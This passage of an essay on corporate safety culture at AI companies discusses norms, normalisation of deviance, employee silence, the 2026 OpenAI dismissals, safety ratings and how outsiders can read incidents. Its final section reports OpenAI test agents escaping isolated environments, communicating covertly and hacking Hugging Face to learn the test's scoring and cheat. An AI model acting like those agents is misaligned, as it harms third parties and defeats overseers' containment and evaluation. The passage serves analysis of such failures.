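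This preference is conditional, so people can follow a norm without liking it. An engineer who would test a model thoroughly whatever her colleagues did is acting on her own conviction. If she skips the last round of tests because everyone else does and she thinks they would resent a delay, she is following a norm, even if she considers it a bad one.

Suppose 70 of a company's 100 engineers would rather launch later and test more. A new engineer sees every product go out on schedule and concludes that people here launch on time. When someone asks for another week, the manager sighs and a colleague jokes about perfectionists, so she concludes that people also disapprove of delay. She keeps her doubts to herself and ships on time. The next recruit then sees one more person who seems to approve of the pace. The 70 may each wrongly believe they are in a small minority because they see one another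 keeping to the schedule.

Careful employees may each wrongly believe that their colleagues are more comfortable with risk than they are themselves, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among Princeton students, who typically thought that other students were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, though the women's did not. Employees may likewise begin by misjudging how much risk their colleagues want to take and end up wanting to take that much themselves.

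The evidence from AI companies is thinner. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman from 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, since the lawmakers took it from The New York Times. It also shows only that executives wanted speed, whereas a norm in Bicchieri's sense needs staff who go along with speed because of one another. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) repeats David Robinson's remark that he and his colleagues were too "busy sprinting"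 to consider big changes, which is closer to evidence of such a norm.

Some staff clearly want a slower pace. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 people signed a petition to slow frontier development. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, who then worked on OpenAI's safety team, guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. A signed petition can't show whether the rest like the pace or are keeping quiet for the same reasons as the 70 engineers, but an anonymous survey could.

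### From anomaly to accepted risk

Norms explain why people don't object to a danger they can see. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted to explain how people stop seeing something as dangerous. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

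The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. Hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring. They found a plausible cause, and their tests suggested that a ring could lose a good deal more material and still seal. So they classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again.

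Vaughan found the same cycle repeated over the following years. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and NASA launched. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next review. At first engineers could tolerate damage to the primary ring because there was a backup. By 1985 gas had damaged a backup too. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, but the manager responsible for the boosters waived it for each flight. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to accept as normal what would have alarmed an outsider, or alarmed them a few years earlier.

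The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was much colder. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, which was patchy because a ring had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew the advice. The engineers had compared only the damaged flights with one another, and so missed a pattern that the commission investigating the disaster later found. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones.

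A record of safe launches also proves less than it seems to. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle mission. If each mission had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe missions in a row would still have been

0.96^24 ≈ 0.38, or about 38 per cent.

Even at a 10 per cent risk per mission, the chance of flying 24 missions without a disaster would have been about 8 per cent. An AI company that has released a couple of dozen models without a catastrophe is in much the same position. Its record rules out a very high risk per release, but not a risk that almost everybody would find intolerable.

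Vaughan rejected the view that NASA's managers were "amoral calculators" who knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. She argued that they broke no rules that night and applied the standards of proof that they and the engineers had used for years. Her critics think this excuses the managers too easily. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she attributed the decision to culture when she should have attributed it to power, since the engineers who knew the joints best opposed the launch and their superiors overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure could kill people. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to fly.

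Vaughan could reply that the same engineers had accepted the damage in earlier reviews, and that a worry without good numbers was weak by their own professional standards. That explains why the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe. But it doesn't explain why the managers won the argument, and Perrow seems right about that. The difference affects how we should judge NASA. If its managers had honestly stopped seeing a serious risk, their fault was closer to negligence, but if they saw it and overrode the objection to keep to the schedule, they were reckless. A long process of normalisation can also end in a reckless decision, if someone describes the danger plainly and the managers go ahead anyway.

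In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts, after years of treating strikes by falling foam as a maintenance problem. The investigators found the same pattern as in the Challenger disaster, although many of the people had changed. This is some of the best evidence that normalisation can be an institutional vice, but it doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she helped the investigators write that part of their report.

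Something similar may have happened with security at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express, five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. Each year without a known theft could have made this arrangement look safer. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

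But Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, gives an explanation closer to Perrow's. He thinks AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. On his account, they see the risk and choose to take it. To show normalisation in Vaughan's sense, one would need a series of the company's own reviews in which it accepted a little more risk each time.

### What people keep to themselves

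The Thiokol engineers at least spoke up, which people in many workplaces don't do. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them.

Employees' willingness to speak can greatly affect what a company learns. Suppose five employees notice the same flaw and decide independently whether to report it. If each has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 97 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 41 per cent. The company will then, more often than not, remain unaware of a flaw that five of its employees have seen, although nobody decided to conceal it.

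In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company and kept the promise secret. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and apologised for the clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them, except where the promise was mutual. But the threat could have kept people quiet even if the company never carried it out.

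That same month Jan Leike resigned. He had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model, and that it was all right if this delayed releases. Leike had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, so they almost certainly knew his view. His case is evidence that he warned them but that the warning changed too little, at least in his opinion.

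In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements against critics, to let staff report risks anonymously, and not to retaliate against those who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record.

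Some of this has changed. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain employees of frontier companies who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, even if no crime is involved. Employees have also become much more outspoken. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes both posts. They count against any claim that OpenAI's staff were simply too afraid to speak.

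### Three dismissals in 2026

Within weeks, OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. After a news site wrote about a secret technique behind the Astra model, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and asked to see the three employees' messages with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set Signal messages on their phones to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

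OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Global News, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman added that using Signal was against the rules but was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled. It told Forlini, who wrote *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), only that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

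All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, although he was its technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed its secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

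Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish for legal reasons, and the three have their reputations to defend. But even a justified dismissal can silence other employees if they don't know the reason for it. Someone who has seen three outspoken colleagues go, and doesn't know which of their actions led to the dismissals, will probably avoid anything similar. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and feared that those norms were now shifting. In Bicchieri's terms, their former colleagues no longer know what others expect of them. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

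They also claimed that their dismissal was having a chilling effect. The evidence for this so far comes mostly from them, though the claim is plausible. OpenAI replied in a staff memo that it strongly agreed with their recommendations and does not "terminate employees for raising concerns" (quoted in KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI's critics have also made demands that are hard to meet together. Staff complained for years that too many people could see its secrets, and in October 2026 federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Stricter rules on information are a reasonable response, but they also make it riskier for a safety researcher to ask an outside expert for help.

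A month after the dismissals, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as assessors. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects the relationships to deepen. But as the programme stands, employees can't count on being able to raise a worry with such an assessor in confidence.

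### Rewards and departures

A company may also invite its staff to speak freely while paying them for something else. Wells Fargo had ethics rules, but it pressed its branch staff to meet sales targets. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank because employees had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. It had dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices over five years but kept the targets throughout, so their replacements faced the same choice between missing a target and cheating.

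At an AI company, a launch date can work like a sales target. If managers praise a team for meeting the date and nobody notices an accident that extra testing prevented, people will learn that meeting the date counts for more than testing. Employees whose savings are mostly in company shares also have a financial reason to avoid delay. They may lose money if it lowers the company's value, especially just before the company sells shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do. This doesn't show that any particular employee has changed a safety judgement for money. But Collins points out that a company's culture and policies shape its staff's traits by rewarding some and punishing others, so a person may become bolder at such a company than she would have been elsewhere.

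Rewards also affect who stays. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that people join organisations that suit them, organisations choose people who fit, and those who don't fit tend to leave, so the remaining staff become more alike. By May 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. At least four of them seem not to have signed the November 2023 letter in which 95 per cent of staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive. The company had reportedly fired two of the eight for allegedly leaking information. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI removed the head of the team responsible for catastrophic risks in July 2024 and that his successor stepped down in spring 2025, although both moved to other work inside the company.

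An invented example shows what such departures can do. Of a company's 100 staff, 30 are cautious. Each year a third of the cautious staff leave, but only a tenth of the others. The company replaces everyone who goes, and 30 per cent of its recruits are cautious. In the first year it loses 10 cautious people and seven others, and about five of the 17 recruits are cautious, so the cautious share falls to about 25 per cent. If *c* is the number of cautious staff in one year, the number in the next is

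(2/3)*c* + 0.3 × [*c*/3 + (100 − *c*)/10] ≈ 0.737*c* + 3.

After five years about 15 per cent of the staff are cautious, and the share eventually settles near 11 per cent. It falls even though nobody changes their mind and 30 per cent of recruits are cautious, the same proportion as in the original staff. To keep the share at 30 per cent with these rates of departure, about 59 per cent of recruits would have to be cautious.

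Fast growth weakens the effect. If the company doubled in size every year and everything else stayed the same, the cautious share would settle near 26 per cent, because so many of the staff would always be new. But however fast the company grew, only about 9 per cent of the people still there five years after joining would be cautious. Long-serving staff usually have the most influence over a company's norms, so the company could become bolder than its staff as a whole.

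Unlike the other mechanisms, selection makes careful people scarcer at the company, so even a summativist could accept the result. Nobody has published the rates at which cautious and less cautious staff leave OpenAI, and some cautious people have joined it. Balesni and Korbak joined after leading an influential paper on monitoring AI systems in 2025. Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, so selection that makes one company bolder may make another more careful, at least at first.

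### Thirty interviews in Britain

Selection and norms can also encourage good conduct. In *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 people at five technology businesses in Britain, including a large internet provider, two large software companies and a small recruitment start-up. The researchers had set out to study character and leadership, and were surprised by how readily most of the employees talked about their company's values, such as teamwork and a willingness to challenge the status quo.

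The researchers grouped what they heard into three themes. Employees learned the values from colleagues who set an example, trusted values that truthfully described what working at the company was like, and took up values that matched their own. One employee said that people from big American technology firms sometimes arrived with an ego and struggled, because the culture had something like "antibodies" against it. If somebody acted selfishly, others would remark in the corridor that it wasn't very collaborative. Such remarks are the kind of mild penalty Bicchieri describes, used here to enforce a norm that people like.

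Several employees said that the values had attracted them to the company or kept them there, much as Schneider would predict, and some said that the company had changed them as people. But a founder called such values "corporatey things", and a graduate recruit thought the words had little substance.

The study is weak evidence that a company's values make its staff behave well. People at each company helped choose who took part, and questions about character may have encouraged flattering answers. The researchers did not check what anyone had actually done. They also spoke only to current employees, so they missed anyone the values had driven away. They finished in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and none of the five businesses was a frontier AI company that had to consider catastrophic risks.

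At AI companies, too, newcomers probably learn what the workplace expects and people probably stay where they feel they belong. Whether this makes a company safer depends on what its staff believe in. If most of them joined because they thought the company had to build powerful AI before its rivals, they could say that its values match their own perfectly and still be too ready to launch.

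## How can an outsider judge a company's character?

Outsiders see very little of the norms, silence and selective departures inside a company, so they have to judge its character from its published policies, the grades other organisations give it, what its employees write or say, and the accidents that become public. Any of this is evidence about character only if careful and reckless companies would tend to produce different results. A polished safety policy isn't evidence if both kinds of company would publish one.

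Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They want independent auditors to see the confidential records. Until then, outsiders need to know what each kind of public evidence measures.

### What the safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scores 0 per cent if it doesn't mention the practice, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges it, and 50 per cent if it covers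 it moderately well. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18.

Three of the criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" is about whether the framework expresses a strong commitment to managing risk. "Risk culture" is about whether it promises to build such a culture or includes parts of one, such as training and safety drills. "Speak-up culture" is about whistleblowing procedures. These are the scores, in per cent, of the five leading AI developers and the chipmaker NVIDIA:

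| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 |
| xAI | 50 | 50 | 75 | 58 |
| NVIDIA | 25 | 75 | 10 | 37 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower for risk culture, the second of the three criteria. Only Meta, Naver and Cohere scored that low on all three criteria combined.

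The scores rate what companies wrote in their documents. NVIDIA scored 75 per cent because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for compulsory training in information security, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) scored the same for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

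Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores will be too low for a company with good habits but little detail in its document, and too high for one that breaks detailed promises. xAI scored well on culture, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing. Its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Culture also makes up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so a company that scored zero on culture would lose only 2.5 percentage points.

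A gap in a company's policy may reveal slightly more about its character than good drafting does. A company that has no wish to punish whistleblowers has little to lose by promising not to, so an outsider has reason to ask why the promise is missing. The reason may only be that its lawyers were cautious.

An outsider can learn more from how a company revises its commitments than from any single version of them. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its promises and dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. The final version also left out the draft's specific limits for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft limits on hacking. Stelling and colleagues do not claim to know why xAI made these changes, and a company may have good reasons to revise a badly chosen limit. But a careful company would want to explain why it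 had removed a limit that its model exceeded.

### Letter grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, grades companies on more than their safety frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but outside experts assign the grades. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the six areas they assess: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

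In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, and warns that they don't certify how safely any particular model performs. OpenAI did best in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found the top four companies had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development.

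The index covers some of what companies do as well as what they promise, so it is better evidence of conduct than the framework scores. This may be why xAI comes second in the table above but fails here. But the reviewers depend on public material and on what companies choose to tell them. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey for the previous edition. A company that doesn't answer gives reviewers less to credit, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as well as carelessness.

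Changes in rank need similar caution. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A vice seldom disappears in a few months, so these changes probably reflect recent practices, or what the companies disclosed about them, more than character. Anthropic's C+, the top grade, is also hard to interpret. It shows that the reviewers thought Anthropic less deficient than its rivals, but the company could be careful or only less careless than the others.

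### A million complaints about work

Employees know things about a company's habits that no framework mentions, and many of them write about their jobs anonymously. Meyer (2023), in *The epistemic vices of corporations*, analysed 1.3 million reviews of 868 American companies posted on the website Glassdoor between 2008 and 2020. There were about 1,500 reviews per company on average. Meyer wanted to know which epistemic vices companies have, without assuming they are the same ones people have.

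Meyer adapted the method psychologists had used to identify the "big five" personality traits. They had assumed that ordinary language has a word for every important difference in personality, and that ordinary people are good judges of which words apply to whom. Meyer therefore started with the 960 adjectives that appeared at least once in every 10,000 reviews. He and two other researchers separately picked out those that criticise how an organisation deals with information, such as "disorganized" and "rigid", which produced a list of 82. For each of these, an algorithm trained on the reviews found the five words closest in meaning, which for "bureaucratic" included common misspellings. Meyer then counted how often each group of words appeared in the negative comments about each company.

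The last step was factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding measurements that rise and fall together. If staff at the same companies tend to write both "manipulative" and "untrustworthy", the two words probably describe the same trait. Meyer removed the words that fitted no trait clearly, which left 31 words and six traits. These traits accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in how often the 31 words came up.

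He named the six vices incompetence, dishonesty, unreliability, fragmentation, ambiguity and complexity. An unreliable company cannot dependably produce, share or store knowledge. In a fragmented one, the hierarchy or friction between departments keeps knowledge from spreading. Ambiguity comes from conflicting roles and instructions, and complexity from convoluted processes. One reviewer complained of unreliability at a company that was "still a little disorganized from growing so quickly", so some people did not learn what they needed to know. The same complaint could apply to any fast-growing AI company.

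Employees tended to blame incompetence, ambiguity and dishonesty on people, often managers, but unreliability, fragmentation and complexity on systems and structures. Meyer argues that fragmentation and complexity can belong only to collectives. This supports the view that some company vices have no counterpart in individuals. However, the evidence only shows how employees talk, and a summativist could still say that they speak imprecisely.

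The six traits may also look more distinct than they are. Meyer counted each word together with its closest neighbours, and words with similar meanings can share neighbours. "Unstructured", "disorganized" and "chaotic" fit the same trait almost perfectly, perhaps partly because he counted some of the same words three times.

For anyone worried about AI companies, the bigger problem is that staff reviews may not reveal some vices. Arrogance did not emerge as a separate vice, and the word "arrogant" was grouped under incompetence. Meyer suggests that some vices may be stealthy, so that people who share them don't notice them. If so, staff reviews are least likely to reveal arrogance where it is most widespread. Recklessness was unlikely to emerge because he selected words about handling information. He also leaves open which of the six vices are associated with misconduct.

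Some complaints could even be signs that a company is careful. An engineer who needs four signatures before a launch may well call the company bureaucratic. A well-run nuclear power station might get bad employee reviews for the same reason.

### From pathological to generative

One scale of safety culture avoids this problem by looking at how organisations handle bad news. In 2004 the American sociologist Ron Westrum distinguished three types of organisation. In a pathological one, people hoard or hide information, and leaders punish anyone who brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, bad news has to go through the proper channels and may get no further. In a generative one, people look for bad news, and they respond to failure by investigating it rather than finding someone to blame.

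The psychologist Patrick Hudson and his colleagues, working with the oil and gas industry, turned this into a five-step ladder. People in a pathological organisation mainly care about not getting caught. A reactive organisation takes safety seriously after each accident. A calculative one has systems for managing the hazards it knows about, and a proactive one also looks for hazards that haven't yet caused harm. At the top is the generative organisation, where safety is part of how everyone works.

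Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a monitoring tool misses some of what a model does. In a pathological company, her manager tells her to keep quiet. In a reactive one, nobody repairs the tool until a model slips past it. A calculative company records the fault but launches on time if its checklist doesn't cover that tool. A proactive company repairs the tool and checks whether other tools have the same weakness. In a generative company, her colleagues check their own tools as soon as they hear about it, without waiting for instructions.

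Researchers can place a company on such a scale by surveying its staff. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim describe doing this with software teams. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as that those who bring bad news are not punished for it. The method works poorly in the companies where it matters most, because staff who fear punishment may not answer honestly. A company-wide average can also hide one frightened team. An outsider who relies on news stories instead will mostly hear about failures.

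The scale is also worse at detecting recklessness than negligence. It measures how well warnings are passed on within a company, but a company could welcome every warning and then knowingly take the risk.

### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Tom's Hardware gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, which came about every three and a half months on average. According to The Indian Express, he had also helped draft OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It ranked second of 12 in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so a company can have a policy that compares well with its rivals' and still have a culture that one of the policy's drafters considers broken.

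Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because millions of users will find faults that no laboratory test would reveal, and it is better to find them while the systems are still fairly weak. Robinson argued that "the time for trial and error is over", because the same habits will lead to worse failures as systems become more capable. He asked readers to imagine rogue AI agents that work like teams of hackers, hold hospital computers to ransom and never sleep. He also thought that the companies were learning to build powerful systems faster than they were learning to make those systems act as people intend.

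Stelling and colleagues give a reason to take this argument seriously. Older industries became safer by learning from accidents, but an irreversible disaster would leave no chance to apply the lesson. In Hudson's terms, Robinson was describing a reactive company, which is dangerous in a business where such a disaster is possible.

According to Financial Express, he proposed that AI companies bring in safety expertise from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and that they develop new science for controlling powerful systems when they act on their own. He wanted the leading companies to plan slowly and have several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He thought new rules or laws would not be enough without a change of culture. He also called for humility, which he said does not come naturally to people "who have succeeded through their extreme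 confidence".

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A pause delays a company's work and costs it money, so it is better evidence than a statement of values. But the reply only partly answers Robinson, because a reactive company may also pause after something has gone wrong. The answer would be stronger if OpenAI could point to pauses that began when someone noticed a weakness, before any incident.

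Robinson's evidence is better on some points than others. He saw the run-up to a dozen launches, so he was well placed to say whether the pace left people enough time to be careful. He was also criticising a process he had taken part in, which makes him harder to dismiss as an uninformed opponent. But he called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "typical of the industry", and he presumably knows much less about how other companies work. His remarks about Silicon Valley's lack of wisdom are opinions that readers could form for themselves.

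### People who leave and people who stay

Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but that the speed of work at OpenAI made this almost impossible. Other employees may think the pace is fine, or dislike it and stay anyway, and reporters rarely hear from either group. Suppose 1 per cent of the staff at a company of 4,000 think it reckless, and one in ten of those critics resigns in public. That makes four public resignations. A second company of the same size, where half the staff think it reckless but only one critic in 500 dares to resign in public, also has four. An outsider can't tell the two companies apart by counting public resignations without some idea of how freely employees speak.

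Outsiders can learn more from what departing employees describe than from how many leave. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI and so could compare the two. But his starkest warning, that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", is about the technology rather than the company. Someone who believes that nobody can yet build such systems safely will call even the most careful company irresponsible. Critics also complain, as Financial Express notes, that nobody can verify or disprove such warnings. That complaint applies less to his claim that people at Anthropic understood the stakes and raced ahead anyway, because it could be checked against their colleagues' accounts and internal messages.

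Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026, and his letter was even vaguer. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This could describe a serious failing at Anthropic or the ordinary experience of working anywhere. He did not give a specific reason for leaving, so outsiders should not treat his letter as a judgment of the company.

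Testimony is more convincing when people in different jobs describe the same fault years apart. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's safety culture more than two years before Robinson's. If both men were right, the fault outlasted much staff turnover, as one would expect of an institutional vice. But their accounts are not fully independent, because Robinson was already at OpenAI when Leike left and must have known what he had said.

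People who stay are biased too, since their jobs and often their savings depend on the company. Their silence is therefore not an endorsement. The most valuable witnesses may be current employees who describe particular decisions even though speaking hurts their own interests. The next best are former employees whose claims someone still there could check.

### Two incidents in a year

Serious incidents seem more objective than anyone's opinion, and they can be strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has on average 0.1 serious incidents a year and a reckless one 0.3. If incidents happen independently, the chance that a company with an average of *λ* incidents a year will have exactly two in a given year is

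e^(−*λ*) × *λ*² / 2.

This gives a probability of two incidents in a year of about 0.45 per cent for the careful company and 3.3 per cent for the reckless one, so two incidents are about 7 times as likely if the company is reckless. Someone who had put the chance that the company was reckless at 20 per cent should now put it at about 65 per cent.

A year without incidents is much weaker evidence. The chance of one is about 90 per cent for the careful company and 74 per cent for the reckless one, which favours carefulness by only 1.2 to 1. It would take about ten such years to cancel out the year with two incidents.

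All this assumes that outsiders hear about every incident. If they don't, a company that reports its failures honestly can look worse than a rival that hides them. Suppose the careful company discloses all its incidents, while the reckless one discloses only a third, chosen at random. Each then discloses 0.1 a year on average. Any number of disclosures is equally likely from either company, so an outsider can't use the count to tell them apart. If the reckless company discloses only a fifth of its incidents, the careful company is nearly three times as likely to disclose two in a year.

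The figure of 7 to 1 also depends on the two incidents having separate causes. If the same faulty software led to both, they are closer to a single event, which would favour recklessness by only about 2.5 to 1. A careful company that runs three times as many risky tests as its rival could also have as many incidents, so it is fairer to compare incidents per test or per launch, if the companies publish those numbers.

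Outsiders can partly avoid the disclosure problem by giving more weight to incidents that are hard for a company to hide. For example, if its AI agents break into another firm's systems, the victim may discover the attack and report it even if the company doesn't.

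## What do the incidents of 2026 show about the companies?

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported a break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found evidence that the intruders had been OpenAI's AI agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of their usual safeguards and relied on isolated test environments to contain them. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a task from a test called ExploitGym.

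*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents instead found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

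The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. With that much access they could have done far more damage, so it was partly luck that they targeted only a test.

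### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's report traces the agents' behaviour back to the spring, but OpenAI pieced much of this together afterwards. An event shows what the company was aware of only if somebody there noticed it at the time. On OpenAI's account, this is what its staff had noticed:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI's staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet from a test environment that should have prevented it | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
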